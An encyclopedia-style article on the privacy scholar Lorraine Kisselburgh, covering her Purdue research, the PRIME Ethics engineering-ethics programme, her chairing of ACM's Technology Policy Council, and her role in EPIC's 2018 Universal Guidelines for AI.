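# Lorraine Kisselburgh: career in communication research and AI policy

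## Who is Lorraine Kisselburgh, and what did she do at Purdue?

Lorraine Kisselburgh is a social scientist who studies how people live with new technologies, with a focus on privacy. She worked in computing for more than twenty years, earned a doctorate in communication at Purdue University in 2008 and joined its faculty. She then moved into technology policy. She was the first chair of the Association for Computing Machinery's Technology Policy Council and, by mid-2026, a board member of the Center for AI and Digital Policy.

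Purdue is a public research university in West Lafayette, Indiana. Its Center for Education and Research in Information Assurance and Security (CERIAS) brings together people from many departments who work on computer security and privacy. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is an international computing society with about 100,000 members. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) is a research and advocacy group in Washington, DC. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a non-profit founded in 2020, rates national AI policies and trains policy researchers.

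| Dates | Post | Body |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2008; exact dates unknown | Programmer, analyst, administrator of IT systems and services | Higher education; employer unknown |
| From 2008; end date unknown, probably before mid-2016 | Assistant professor of communication | Purdue |
| 2012 to at least 2022; end date unknown | Faculty fellow | CERIAS, Purdue |
| 2016; exact dates unknown | Visiting research scientist | Weldon School of Biomedical Engineering, Purdue |
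| 2016 to at least 2022; exact dates unknown | Visiting faculty, later lecturer | Center for Entrepreneurship, Purdue |
| 2017–2018 | Member-at-large, US Technology Policy Committee | ACM |
| 2018; exact dates unknown | Member, code of ethics task force | ACM |
| 2018 | Scholar in residence | EPIC |
| 2019–2021 | Chair, Technology Policy Council | ACM |
| 2021–2025 | Past chair, Technology Policy Council | ACM |
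| 2019–2023 | Member, Policy Award Committee (chair 2024–2025) | ACM |
| 2020–2023 | Member, TechBriefs Committee | ACM |
| By mid-2026 | Board member | CAIDP |

ACM publishes dates of service for most of its offices. The dates for Kisselburgh's time at Purdue come mainly from short biographies that different organizations wrote at different times, and they sometimes conflict.

### Education and the years in computing

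Kisselburgh holds an AB from the University of Southern California and an MS and a PhD from Purdue, according to her CERIAS profile. The profile gives a year only for the doctorate and omits the subjects of the two earlier degrees. It does list her articles in the *Journal of Motor Behavior* and *Acta Psychologica*, which suggests some work in experimental psychology. A later author note lists "human performance" among her backgrounds, along with communication and computer science.

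Two sources agree that Kisselburgh worked in computing for more than 20 years, but they describe the work differently. EPIC's *Lorraine Kisselburgh*, written after her 2018 residency, says she spent "over 20 years as chief information officer for a large college" before she became an academic. CERIAS says she worked in programming, analysis, policy development and the administration of IT systems and services, and that she directed the development and use of technologies in higher education.

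Her other biographies fit the CERIAS account better. The author note in her 2016 papers on engineering education mentions over twenty years of designing and supporting learning environments in academic settings, but doesn't mention a post as chief information officer. Only EPIC appears to use that title. It may still have some basis, because a "college" can be one division of a large university, and someone who rose from programmer to head of its computing could have held the title by the end. But she is very unlikely to have been chief information officer for the whole period, since she also worked as a programmer and analyst during it, so the CERIAS description is safer to repeat.

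### Posts and honours at Purdue

Kisselburgh became an assistant professor in Purdue's Department of Communication when she finished her doctorate. Purdue's Council on the Status of Women had already given her its Violet Haas Award in 2004 for her efforts on behalf of women at the university. According to EPIC, she also served on several Purdue committees, including the technology policy committee and three strategic planning committees, one of which she chaired.

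CERIAS dates Kisselburgh's Service Learning fellowship to 2008–09 and her CERIAS faculty fellowship to 2012. In 2013 she became a Diversity Faculty Fellow and the first Susan Bulkeley Butler Faculty Scholar. CERIAS's list also includes eleven top-paper awards between 2005 and 2016, from communication societies and the American Society for Engineering Education (ASEE). *Dr. Lorraine Kisselburgh*, a biography that the AI World Society (AIWS) initiative published while she chaired the ACM council, gives totals of more than 50 articles and more than $2 million in research funding.

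No biography gives the date when Kisselburgh's professorship ended. The best evidence is a June 2016 author note in *Assessing a Scaffolded, Interactive, and Reflective Analysis Framework for Developing Ethical Reasoning* (Kisselburgh and Hess, 2016), which lists three visiting affiliations at Purdue for "this year", in biomedical engineering, the Center for Entrepreneurship and CERIAS. A serving professor of communication would normally have listed that post first, so she had probably left it by then, after her faculty honours of 2013. Later notes call her a "former professor of media, technology, and society", which describes her field but does not show that she rose above assistant professor, the only rank that CERIAS records.

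It is also unclear whether she holds any Purdue post in 2026. The latest dated evidence is a conference programme from June 2022, which lists her as a CERIAS fellow and a lecturer in the Center for Entrepreneurship. A live CERIAS page still lists her as a limited term lecturer, but it is poor evidence of what she does now. Somebody added her 2019 ACM chairmanship above a biography that dates from around 2008 or 2009. The newest publications in that biography are from 2008 or "in press", and the "current" projects include an ethnography of cyborg identity.

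### The dissertation on privacy

Kisselburgh's doctoral work, *The social structure and construction of privacy in sociotechnological realms*, began from the observation that networked technology had changed how people interact, how others collect and store information about them, and how visible they are, so older ideas of what privacy is and where its boundaries lie might no longer fit. She set out to rework the concept and then test parts of it on young adults. Her adviser was P. M. Buzzanell, a communication scholar who became a regular co-author.

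The theoretical half uses Robert Craig's 1999 division of communication theory into distinct traditions. Kisselburgh derived seven ways of looking at privacy from these traditions: as identity, as autonomy, and as relational, social, cultural, mediated and discursive. When a stranger reads someone's messages, for example, a theorist of autonomy sees a loss of control, while a relational theorist sees damage to the bond between the people who wrote them.

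The empirical half had two parts. In one, she studied what privacy means to young adults by surveying their attitudes and analyzing themes in how they talked about it. In the other, she used social network analysis, which represents people as points and their ties as lines, then measures the structure of the network. She drew on large-scale data from social network sites and had to develop new methods to access and process the data.

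Kisselburgh found preliminary evidence that caring about privacy does not influence the size of a person's network, its density (the share of possible ties that actually exist) or the person's position in it. Based on distinctive patterns in the networks, she suggested that privacy may affect how the groups within a network cluster and separate. If so, a private person might have as many friends as anyone else but keep family, colleagues and old classmates apart.

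The survey results were firmer, and showed that the young adults had strong concerns about privacy, especially about identity theft, electronic fraud and control over access to their information, although many people at the time assumed that a generation that posted so much about itself online had stopped caring. The young adults described privacy as both personal and interpersonal, and contrasted being in control with being watched. Kisselburgh described the network study as the first empirical study of privacy from a social networks standpoint.

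She also advised a Purdue master's thesis on the subject, *Understanding online self-disclosure through emerging privacy concerns and norms*. Its findings support and extend privacy calculus theory, which holds that people decide what to disclose by weighing the benefits against the risks.

### Location, gender and design teams

Kisselburgh was writing about location privacy before she finished her dissertation. In October 2006 she published a piece on geospatial systems as "technologies of identification" for On the Identity Trail, a research project on anonymity and identity, and EPIC lists data mining and geographic information systems among the topics of her later privacy research. A second line of work, with Buzzanell and B. L. Berkelaar, concerned gender in scientific and technical careers. In their chapter for *Communication Yearbook 33*, they treat the meaning of such work as partly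 created through talk, so the way a society describes engineering affects who can picture themselves doing it. Her third line of work was on collaboration in design. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded a project on collaborative environments for engineering design. This interest led to VizScribe, a visual analytics approach to understanding how designers behave, and later to work that uses wearable devices to study creativity in teams.

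### Teaching engineers to reason about ethics

The NSF also funded PRIME Ethics, the programme for which Kisselburgh is best known in engineering education. AIWS credits her alone, saying she "developed a framework" to improve ethical reasoning among researchers. Purdue University's project page, *PRIME Ethics*, names Andrew Brightman, Jonathan Beever, Justin Hess, Andrew Iliadis, Matthew Krane, Michael Loui and Carla Zoltowski alongside her, and describes her as a co-investigator on both this grant and the design grant.

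Kisselburgh seems to have contributed more to how ethical reasoning was taught than to the philosophy behind it. She was first author of the 2013 and 2014 conference papers that introduced the teaching method, and of the 2016 paper that tested which parts of it mattered. Beever and Brightman alone wrote the 2015 article on the underlying ethical theory.

That philosophy is reflexive principlism, which the team adapted from biomedical ethics. It has four principles: beneficence (do good), nonmaleficence (avoid harm), justice, and respect for autonomy. These are too general to settle anything on their own, so the student has to specify where, when, how and to whom each one applies in the case. The student then balances the principles where they conflict, and finally justifies the decision by its fit with the principles and with professional codes. "Reflexive" means that the student revisits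 and revises the reasoning, much as an engineer revises a design.

The teaching method is Scaffolded, Interactive, and Reflective Analysis, or SIRA. "Scaffolded" means that students get a lot of support at first and less as the problems become harder. Brightman, Beever and colleagues, in *PRIME Ethics*, set out six stages for each case:

1. Students learn the facts and the setting.
2. Each student investigates the perspectives of several stakeholders.
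3. They compare those perspectives with their own.
4. They evaluate the opinions of technical and ethical experts, a stage meant to induce conflict.
5. A small group works towards consensus on the most ethical course of action and justifies it in a report.
6. They reflect on how they applied and balanced the principles.

An introductory module teaches the theory, and four cases follow: a tissue-engineered heart valve for children, the collapse of the Kansas City skywalk, the distribution of devices that diagnose low bone density, and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. In the last case, students consider whether deeper and riskier drilling in the Gulf of Mexico is ethical. They have to account for the interests of BP executives, local business owners and marine life before they can say what "avoid harm" requires.

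Between 2012 and 2015, the team tried the system on more than 60 senior undergraduates, graduate students and practising engineers. They used three measures before and after the course. The Defining Issues Test 2 (DIT2) is an established questionnaire in which people read moral dilemmas, then rate and rank a set of considerations. Scores rise as people rely less on personal interest or maintaining existing norms and more on ideals that others could share. The Engineering Ethical Reasoning Instrument (EERI) has the same structure but uses engineering dilemmas. For the third measure, which the team built itself, students analyse a new case from outside the course, and assessors score the answers against a rubric.

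Brightman and colleagues reported that scores on the engineering instrument rose significantly. Gains on the general test were weaker. On the new case, students improved significantly at identifying, specifying and justifying principles. Their reflectivity, meaning conscious deliberation about their own reasoning, rose only slightly, and the change was not statistically significant.

This last result doesn't quite fit the study that Kisselburgh led. Kisselburgh and Hess wanted to know which features of the method produced the gains, so they asked students to rate the scaffolding, interactive and reflective elements of the course on a 12-item scale. They then used regression to see which ratings predicted ethical reasoning scores, controlling for grades, semester and native language. Ratings of the reflective elements were the strongest predictor. With the other factors held fixed, a student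 who rated those elements one standard deviation higher tended to score 0.433 standard deviations higher on ethical reasoning. The full model accounted for 32% of the variation in scores.

So students who valued the reflective exercises reasoned better, yet the course did little to raise reflectivity as the team measured it. The exercises might improve reasoning without making students' written answers visibly more reflective. It is also possible that better reasoners liked the exercises more, and a regression on students' own ratings cannot rule that out.

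*The Development of Ethical Reasoning*, a companion paper by Hess, Kisselburgh and Zoltowski, compared 11 graduate-level students who attended a weekly discussion with 18 who did almost all of the course online. Both groups made substantial gains on the engineering instrument, and the gains did not differ significantly, although the students with class meetings had a higher opinion of the course. With only 29 students, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The groups also differed at the start, since ten of the 11 classroom students were pursuing doctorates, compared with four of the 18 online.

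The most careful test was a controlled, quasi-experimental study of five semesters of graduate-level teaching, reported in the journal article *Enhancing engineering students' ethical reasoning* (Hess, Beever and colleagues, 2019). Kisselburgh was the fourth of five authors. Engineering-specific scores again rose significantly. Students also became more inclined to take other people's perspectives and less prone to personal distress at others' troubles, but their DIT2 scores showed no change.

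Judgements of the programme depend largely on that split. A generous reading is that the course taught engineers to reason better about engineering, as it was meant to, and that a one-credit class shouldn't be expected to change how they think about moral questions in general. A sceptic would point out that Zoltowski, a member of the team, had helped create the test that showed the gains, and that the older, more widely used test did not confirm them. The evidence supports a claim about ethical reasoning in engineering cases, but not about how engineers behave at work, which none of these studies measured.

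In 2016 the National Academy of Engineering, which advises the US government, named PRIME Ethics an exemplar of engineering ethics education. CERIAS lists this among Kisselburgh's awards, though the academy was recognising the teaching programme and its team. It singled out the programme's step-by-step approach to ethical reasoning and a design that other institutions could reproduce.

### Privacy and the protection of children

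On 24 June 2022, Kisselburgh and Tatiana Ringenberg of Indiana University Bloomington gave a short talk on child sexual abuse material and the measures that companies and governments propose against it. They spoke at a conference in Santa Clara, California, held by USENIX, an association of computing researchers and engineers. The talk combined Kisselburgh's two main interests, privacy and professional ethics. Ringenberg applies language-processing software to social problems online.

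In *A Way Forward*, Ringenberg and Kisselburgh (2022) started from the position that vulnerable and exploited people need privacy more than anyone, and that attempts to protect them have often harmed them. Their two current examples were Apple's approach, which they called "systematic mass surveillance", and British proposals to break end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. They argued that anyone judging such measures must count the future harm the measures risk as well as the harm they prevent. For example, a stalking victim who relies on encrypted messages loses some protection when a government weakens the encryption, even if the police also catch more offenders.

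As an alternative, the speakers proposed designing for survivors and people at risk, with a focus on prevention, harm reduction and recovery rather than enforcement and punishment. They said this would satisfy the whole of ACM's code of ethics "without sacrificing one type of harm to detect another". Supporters of scanning would reply that survivors are also harmed each time images of them circulate, and that prevention does nothing about images already in circulation. By the speakers' own test, the harm of leaving those images undetected must also be weighed.

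## How did she come to lead ACM's technology policy work?

Kisselburgh went from member-at-large of ACM's US Technology Policy Committee (USTPC) to head of ACM's Technology Policy Council in about two years. Both were volunteer roles. ACM gave no reasons for choosing her when it announced the council, but by then she had published on privacy for more than a decade and had served on the US committee.

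Eugene Spafford, a Purdue colleague and the computer scientist who founded CERIAS, may have introduced Kisselburgh to ACM's US committee, though that is a guess from the dates. He was already chairing the committee in July 2013, when ACM still called it USACM. ACM lists him as the committee's past chair from 2016 to 2018, which overlaps with Kisselburgh's time there.

### How ACM makes a policy statement

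ACM has one policy committee for the United States and another for Europe. According to ACM, the Technology Policy Council oversees both and coordinates their work, while each committee deals with policymakers in its own region.

Committees below the council do most of the writing. Under ACM's *US Technology Policy Committee Operating Procedures* (2025), a subcommittee on a particular field drafts a statement, and the wider US committee reviews it and comments. The US committee's executive committee and ACM's management then give final approval. The council doesn't vote on the text, but its chair automatically has a seat on that executive committee. ACM's president also consults the council's chair before appointing the head of the US committee.

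These rules date from January 2025, so the procedure may have been different when Kisselburgh was chair, but the basic arrangement was similar. In August 2021 ACM listed US subcommittees on seven subjects, including privacy, voting, and AI and algorithms, and gave the council's chair an ex officio seat on the European committee. A council chair could therefore influence what the committees worked on without writing any of it, so the fact that ACM published a statement while Kisselburgh was chair is weak evidence that she wrote it.

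### The US committee and the Facebook group

ACM lists Kisselburgh as a member-at-large of the US committee for 2017–2018, while EPIC lists her on the executive committee. Both could be right, since the 2025 rules give two members-at-large a place on the executive committee.

EPIC also says that she chaired the US committee's working group on Facebook and data privacy, a subject close to her dissertation on privacy in social networks. But EPIC gives no dates for the group and mentions nothing that it published, and ACM doesn't include the role in its list of her offices.

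### The 2018 code of ethics

ACM had last revised its Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct in 1992, when most computers sat in one place and few people used the web. By the time it began updating the code, many of the questions members sent to its Committee on Professional Ethics concerned AI, machine learning and robotics, as the committee explained in *Making a Positive Impact*, published in Communications of the ACM. ACM's governing council asked the committee to update the code, and the committee set up an international task force to do it.

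The task force wrote three public drafts. It asked ACM members and interested outsiders to comment on the first, then took comments on the second through a discussion site, email, focus groups and conference workshops. Consultation on the third draft included a survey of members on each principle and closed on 10 February 2018. ACM's governing council adopted the final text on 22 June. ACM (2018) described this as a two-year process, but ACM's *Key Issues and Resources* gives three years.

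On privacy, the first draft required computing professionals to let people review their data and correct mistakes. By the third, the task force had moved to informed consent, which it said was different from burying the terms in a long, unreadable privacy policy. Some commenters wanted an explicit "right to be forgotten". The task force explained in Communications of the ACM's *ACM Code of Ethics* that it thought the term was too closely tied to European law. It instead asked professionals to let people remove their data where appropriate.

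Under the adopted text, which ACM (2018) published as a booklet with case studies, professionals should collect only the minimum personal information necessary and not reuse it for another purpose without consent. They should let people see, correct and delete what a system holds about them, and take special care when merging datasets. In one case study, a medical researcher links anonymized genetic tests, anonymized diagnoses and public social media posts. Each source looks safe alone, but combining them might reveal whose records they are.

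The task force first planned to avoid naming particular technologies so that the code would not become outdated, but the final text names machine learning. Principle 2.5 calls for "extraordinary care" in finding and reducing the risks of machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers should reassess them frequently as it changes in use, or not deploy it. For example, an employer that keeps retraining a hiring model on new applicants couldn't rely on a single check before launch.

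How much this binds anyone is debatable. The third draft used "should" 76 times and "must" three times. The task force argued that principles can conflict, and that a professional who "must" obey two conflicting principles will break the code whatever she does. Some commenters found "the public good" too vague to mean anything. The task force kept the phrase because it was writing for many societies and thought a list of them would be worse. Expulsion was the only penalty in the 1992 code, but the new code allows milder remedies.

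Kisselburgh was one of 19 people on the project task force, as was Spafford. She was not on its seven-member executive committee, which Don Gotterbarn of East Tennessee State University chaired. AIWS dates her membership to 2018, so she may have missed the early drafts. The advice that professionals should become "conversant in the various definitions and forms of privacy" sounds like her, since that was more or less the theme of her dissertation. But ACM credits the text to the whole task force, and any of several members could have written that line.

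### First chair of the council

ACM announced the Technology Policy Council on 20 September 2019 in a release that Clarkson University reprinted as *Clarkson Professor Jeanna Matthews Named to Newly Formed Global Technology Policy Council* (2019). The release establishes the date of Kisselburgh's appointment. The notice from Purdue's CERIAS, *Lorraine Kisselburgh Named as Chair of New ACM Technology Policy Council* (2020), is dated 3 March 2020, more than five months later.

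By then ACM had worked on policy for over 25 years and already had its US and European committees. The council's ten members included the heads of both committees, the internet pioneer Vinton Cerf of Google, and the privacy researchers Lorrie Cranor and Latanya Sweeney. Kisselburgh said in the release that officials everywhere were struggling with how to govern technology, and that ACM could offer "a deep bench of technical expertise".

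During her term, the European committee commented on Britain's National Data Strategy and urged the government, according to ACM's *Public Policy*, to consult marginalized communities when it compiles datasets. The US committee filed a brief in *Van Buren v. United States*, the first Supreme Court case on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. According to ACM SIGAI, the society's special interest group on AI, prosecutors had used this anti-hacking law to charge people who had permission to use a database but misused it. The committee wanted a narrower reading, partly to protect security researchers. The court ruled for Van Buren in June 2021, though the brief may not have influenced the decision.

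### The facial recognition statement

The best-known document from her term is the US committee's statement on facial recognition, published on 30 June 2020. The committee called for an immediate suspension of private and government use wherever harm to established human and legal rights was reasonably foreseeable, which would not have covered unlocking a phone with one's face.

According to ACM (2020), the committee had two connected reasons for calling for facial recognition to be suspended. The technology too often produced results biased by ethnicity, race or gender, and its use had often compromised people's rights to privacy, employment, justice and liberty. The committee expected the software to improve but judged that it was not yet "sufficiently mature", as VentureBeat's *ACM calls for governments and businesses to stop using facial recognition* reported. It also set out principles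 for future rules under five headings: accuracy, transparency, governance, risk management and accountability. Perala (2020), writing for a trade publication on digital identity, described the call for suspension as "nuanced" and highlighted its proposals for regular audits.

James Hendler, a computer scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute who chaired the US committee at the time, explained the reasoning a year later in *Feds are increasing use of facial recognition systems* (The Conversation, 2021). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had tested software from many vendors and found that most systems were better at matching two photographs of the same person for some ethnic groups than for others. A system that works on clear family photographs may also do badly with a grainy image from a moving police car on a misty night, and researchers didn't know how badly.

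Hendler compared this with fingerprints and DNA, which had to pass formal evaluation before police could rely on them. He wanted facial recognition to meet a similar standard before anyone used it in decisions with serious consequences. He also wanted public notice wherever it was in use, clear rules on who is liable for mistakes, and limits on how companies collect images of faces. He gave the example of Clearview AI, which took photographs from social media and other sites without telling the people in them.

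EPIC publicized the statement the same day in *ACM U.S. Technology Policy Committee Calls for Immediate Suspension of Facial Recognition* (2020). On 1 July, EPIC and 37 other groups asked congressional leaders for a moratorium, citing the statement and NIST's tests as evidence of unequal accuracy. Their letter, ACLU's *Facial Recognition Moratorium and Divestment Letter* (2020), described the arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit whom police held for nearly 30 hours after software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter in a blurry surveillance image.

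The groups went further than ACM, arguing that facial recognition would be dangerous even if it were accurate, because governments could use it to follow people to protests, clinics and places of worship. Better software and proper regulation would remove most of the US committee's objection, but a perfectly accurate system would make the groups more worried about tracking.

The statement seems to have had little effect on federal use. In August 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that 18 of the 24 agencies it surveyed used facial recognition and ten planned to expand their use. Amazon, IBM and Microsoft stopped selling it to police pending federal rules, but they announced this earlier in June 2020, before ACM published the statement.

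Kisselburgh's role in the 2020 facial recognition statement is unclear. If the 2025 rules already applied in 2020, she had a seat on the executive committee that approved it. But Newswise credits the statement to the US committee under Hendler, and ACM's notice quotes him rather than her. *Dr. Lorraine Kisselburgh, a leader of Technology Policy of ACM*, published by AIWS, makes her role harder to determine. It describes her as overseeing ACM's policy engagement, then lists the 2020 principles and a 2017 statement on algorithmic transparency as examples of ACM's work. The US and European committees issued the 2017 statement two years before the council existed. It is fair to say that she led the council while one of its committees produced the 2020 statement.

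### TechBriefs and her later offices

One of the council's first plans was to publish short bulletins on new technologies every two months. These became the TechBriefs. ACM says their main purpose is "to inform rather than advocate for specific policies", which sets them apart from a call for a moratorium. Kisselburgh sat on the TechBriefs Committee from 2020 to 2023, but ACM lists its chair in those years as Stuart Shapiro, a former head of the US committee.

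Informing without advocating proved difficult. The TechBrief on facial recognition came out in February 2022, when Kisselburgh no longer chaired the council but was still on the committee. It advised readers to presume that such systems are biased unless there is evidence otherwise, and said that companies and governments increasingly saw not using the technology as the only responsible choice. Biometric Update's *ACM public briefing emphasizes facial recognition risks, SIA argues for responsible policy* pointed out that the brief also described growing government use and a growing market, without explaining the contradiction.

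The Security Industry Association, a trade group, argued that buyers could avoid biased software by consulting NIST's results. This is a reasonable answer to the finding that most systems treat groups differently, since a buyer can choose one that doesn't, but it is weaker against Hendler's point about misty nights and moving cars, because software that scores well in a test may still make bad matches on the street.

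Hendler had succeeded Kisselburgh as chair of the council by August 2021. ACM lists Kisselburgh as past chair until 2025, but it also lists Virginia Dignum as chair from 2024, when Hendler would presumably have become past chair. The dates may be imprecise, or ACM may have kept Kisselburgh in the role.

The last office ACM listed for her, as of November 2025, was chair of the ACM Policy Award committee, with a term ending in 2025. She had earlier been a member of the committee, whose ACM page leaves the chair's name blank. The award recognizes contributions to technology policy. Princeton University's *Edward Felten wins ACM Policy Award* (2026) reported that Felten received it in May 2026, after her listed term had ended, for work that included exposing weaknesses in electronic voting systems.

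## What was her part in the Universal Guidelines for AI?

Kisselburgh was EPIC's Scholar in Residence in 2018. The residency is her earliest documented work with Marc Rotenberg, a specialist in privacy law who was then EPIC's president. Its exact months are unknown, but she was still signing with that title on 26 October.

The best-known product of that year was the Universal Guidelines for AI, a short statement of twelve principles that EPIC and its allies released in Brussels on 23 October 2018. Kisselburgh says she helped develop the guidelines. Rotenberg seems to have led the drafting, and no published account credits Kisselburgh with a particular principle.

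### How the guidelines came about

EPIC had campaigned for "algorithmic transparency" since 2014. In May 2018 the White House held an AI summit that was closed to the public. According to EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2018), EPIC, ACM and other scientific societies then joined nearly 100 experts to petition the White House to invite public comment on AI policy. The guidelines gave EPIC something specific to ask for.

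A consultation draft of The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) is dated 9 October, two weeks before the launch, and gives an email address for comments. The Public Voice is a coalition of civil society groups that EPIC helps to run. On 15 October, Paul (2018) reported on EPIC's blog that Rotenberg had asked several groups for input, including EPIC's advisory board. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence of EPIC* (2018) has the same draft wording and names only Rotenberg as its proposer.

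The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, one of the advisers, visited EPIC's staff to discuss fairness. According to EPIC, she said it is hard to require an algorithm to be fair because "there is no source of ground truth", meaning no independent record of which decisions would have been fair. Rotenberg suggested that this might be a reason to leave decisions to people. Dwork replied that AI systems were not much worse than people, and that something can be useful without being perfect.

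The drafters built on older texts. CSISAC's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a notice from the body that represents civil society at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), names the 2009 Madrid Privacy Declaration as the main reference. The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Explanatory Memorandum and References* (2018) also lists the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the 2017 statement on algorithmic transparency from ACM's US committee. Kisselburgh was serving on that committee, so she would have known the statement well.

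Rotenberg helped organize the launch symposium and moderated one of its two panels. The programme, The Public Voice's *AI, Ethics, and Fundamental Rights* (2018), does not list Kisselburgh as a speaker or organizer.

### What Kisselburgh contributed

In *Next Steps on the U.S. AI Bill of Rights* (2021), Kisselburgh and Rotenberg wrote that they "helped develop" the guidelines with computer scientists and legal experts. The biographies in CAIDP's 2023 *Universal Guidelines for AI* also say that she "helped develop" the guidelines, and that Rotenberg "helped draft" the text. The difference in wording is weak evidence that their roles differed. EPIC's biography of Kisselburgh mentions the residency but not the guidelines.

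The best evidence of her work at EPIC is a set of comments she signed with Rotenberg and Haley Hinkle, an EPIC clerk. EPIC sent the ten pages of comments to the National Science Foundation three days after the launch, urging it to build the guidelines into the US government's strategic plan for AI research. The comments go through the plan's seven strategies and explain what the principles would require under each.

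Kisselburgh may well have written parts of the comments, but three people signed the document, so it is impossible to be sure. One passage warns that a system modelled on young adults in the United States would probably not be valid for older people in Africa, a social scientist's point about samples. Another discusses hiring and pay software that disadvantaged women, a subject close to her research on gender in technical careers.

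She also endorsed the guidelines as an individual, as did Eugene Spafford, James Hendler and Jonathan Beever, her colleague on the PRIME Ethics programme. She may have recruited some of them, but ACM had already worked with EPIC on the White House petition, and Spafford and Hendler might have signed anyway.

Kisselburgh discussed the origins of the guidelines at an anniversary event in Washington on 5 October 2023. The agenda in CAIDP's *Universal Guidelines for AI* (2023) lists a half-hour "fireside" chat in which Merve Hickok, then CAIDP's president, was to interview her. CAIDP does not appear to have published a recording or transcript, so the conversation does not help establish who wrote which parts of the guidelines.

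### The twelve principles

The guidelines apply to AI systems that affect people's rights. They consist of two rights for individuals, eight obligations for the institutions that develop or use AI, and two prohibitions.

| Type | Principle | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Transparency | People can learn the basis of an AI decision about them |
| Right | Human determination | A person makes the final decision |
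| Obligation | Identification | The public can find out which institution is responsible |
| Obligation | Fairness | Systems do not reflect unfair bias or discriminate impermissibly |
| Obligation | Assessment and accountability | Institutions weigh purpose, benefits and risks before deployment, and answer for decisions |
| Obligation | Accuracy, reliability and validity | Decisions meet all three standards |
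| Obligation | Data quality | Institutions know where their data came from and check its quality and relevance |
| Obligation | Public safety | Institutions assess and control the risks of systems that operate physical devices |
| Obligation | Cybersecurity | Institutions secure their systems against attack |
| Obligation | Termination | Institutions shut down systems that people can no longer control |
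| Prohibition | Secret profiling | No institution runs a secret profiling system |
| Prohibition | Unitary scoring | No national government keeps a general-purpose score on its citizens or residents |

The ban on scoring applies only to governments. The drafters recognized that companies might create similar scores, but thought competition and regulation could restrain them.

The right to transparency covers the factors, logic and techniques behind a decision. A customer whose bank turns down her loan could ask which facts counted against her and how the system used them. In their memorandum, the drafters traced this right to privacy laws such as the US Privacy Act and the GDPR. They accepted that a person may not be able to interpret a particular decision, but still wanted an explanation to be possible. This is hard for a large neural network, because its own engineers often can't say why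 it produced a given output. Dwork favoured making code available but did not think it would solve the problem. She preferred to ask why a system treats two similar people differently when they differ in one minor factor, such as the region they live in.

The memorandum narrows the right to a human determination, which looks absolute in the guidelines. Because a self-driving car can't wait for a person to approve each turn of the wheel, the drafters interpreted the right as a requirement that a person assess the outcome when an automated system fails. This is more practical, but somebody has to notice the failure first, and an applicant whom software wrongly screens out may never learn that there was anything to review.

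The duty to terminate begins when human control of a system is "no longer possible". The drafters called it the "ultimate statement of accountability" because it presumes that systems must stay under human control. Kisselburgh and Rotenberg later wrote that it covers systems from power grid controllers to semi-autonomous weapons. They also said it requires more than a "human in the loop", because the institution itself must keep control. For example, an engineer could sit at the console of a grid controller and still be unable to override it.

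### A hiring decision under the guidelines

The comments that Kisselburgh signed repeatedly used Amazon's recruiting software as an example. About two weeks before the launch, Reuters had reported that the software was biased against women. The software had learned from the records of successful past employees, who were mostly men.

Suppose another company buys a similar tool, and it rejects a woman for an engineering job. The company should have followed several of the principles before she applied. It should have assessed the tool's risks and asked whose careers it was trained on. It should also have tested the tool on people like its own applicants, because software that predicts well in one population may fail in another. Finally, it should have looked for unfair bias, which according to the drafters means examining more than the numbers. If a company has unfairly promoted few women,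 a tool could accurately predict who gets promoted there and still repeat that unfairness.

After the rejection, the applicant has a right to know which institution is responsible and which factors led to the decision. If the tool has failed, a person must reassess her application. The public safety obligation doesn't apply, because the tool doesn't control a physical device. The ban on unitary scoring doesn't apply either, because it covers only national governments and the employer is private.

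In the comments, EPIC went further and argued that the duty to terminate also covers hiring systems that an assessment has found to be unfair, invalid or discriminatory. That stretches the text, because managers who can switch off a biased tool have not lost control of it. The assessment obligation better supports the same conclusion, since under the memorandum it also applies to systems already in use, and a project with substantial risks should not go ahead.

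### What changed in the last two weeks

Between 9 and 23 October the drafters left three principles unchanged (transparency, human determination and cybersecurity) and reworded the other nine. The Public Voice's final text is stronger than the draft in some places. The draft already made institutions responsible for AI decisions, and the drafters added a requirement to evaluate a system before deploying it. They also told institutions to implement safety controls as well as assess risks. They added funders to the institutions with primary responsibility for AI, which suited a group about to lobby the National Science Foundation.

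Other changes made the principles narrower and easier to defend. The draft barred systems from reflecting any "bias". The drafters believed that every automated system reflects bias, so no system could have complied, and they changed the wording to "unfair bias". This met part of Dwork's objection, whether or not she prompted it, but the drafters offered no test of unfairness beyond saying that it often depends on context. The draft also banned governments from keeping any "score" on citizens, which could have included marks in state exams. The final ban covers only general-purpose scores.

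The drafters also dropped a requirement that decisions be replicable and a rule that secondary uses of data must not go beyond the original purpose of collection. Omitting the data rule is surprising for a privacy group, and for Kisselburgh, who had just worked on an ACM code with a similar rule. The drafters did not explain the omission in the memorandum.

The change to the termination duty may matter most. The draft required an institution to shut down a system if the institution "will lose control" of it, so the institution would have had to act on a prediction. The final wording seems to let the institution wait until it has lost control.

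### Who endorsed them

Most of the endorsements came early. On launch day, EPIC's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Announced in Brussels* (2018) reported endorsements from more than 150 experts and 40 organizations. Two days later, EPIC (2018) counted over 200 individuals and 50 organizations. By 8 April 2019, more than 260 experts and 60 organizations had endorsed the guidelines, according to EPIC's *European Commission Releases AI Policy Report* (2019). In November 2021, Kisselburgh and Rotenberg reported more than 300 experts and 60 organizations. In March 2022, EPIC (2022) still cited "more than 250" experts, probably because it had copied an older figure.

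The supporters included the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the European consumer organization BEUC, the former chess champion Garry Kasparov, and Giovanni Buttarelli, then the European Data Protection Supervisor. But anyone could sign online, and nobody seems to have cleaned up the list. CAIDP's copy includes an organization in Fiji called "Nn3rBi4GwJMRk" and lists John Podesta of the Center for American Progress twice.

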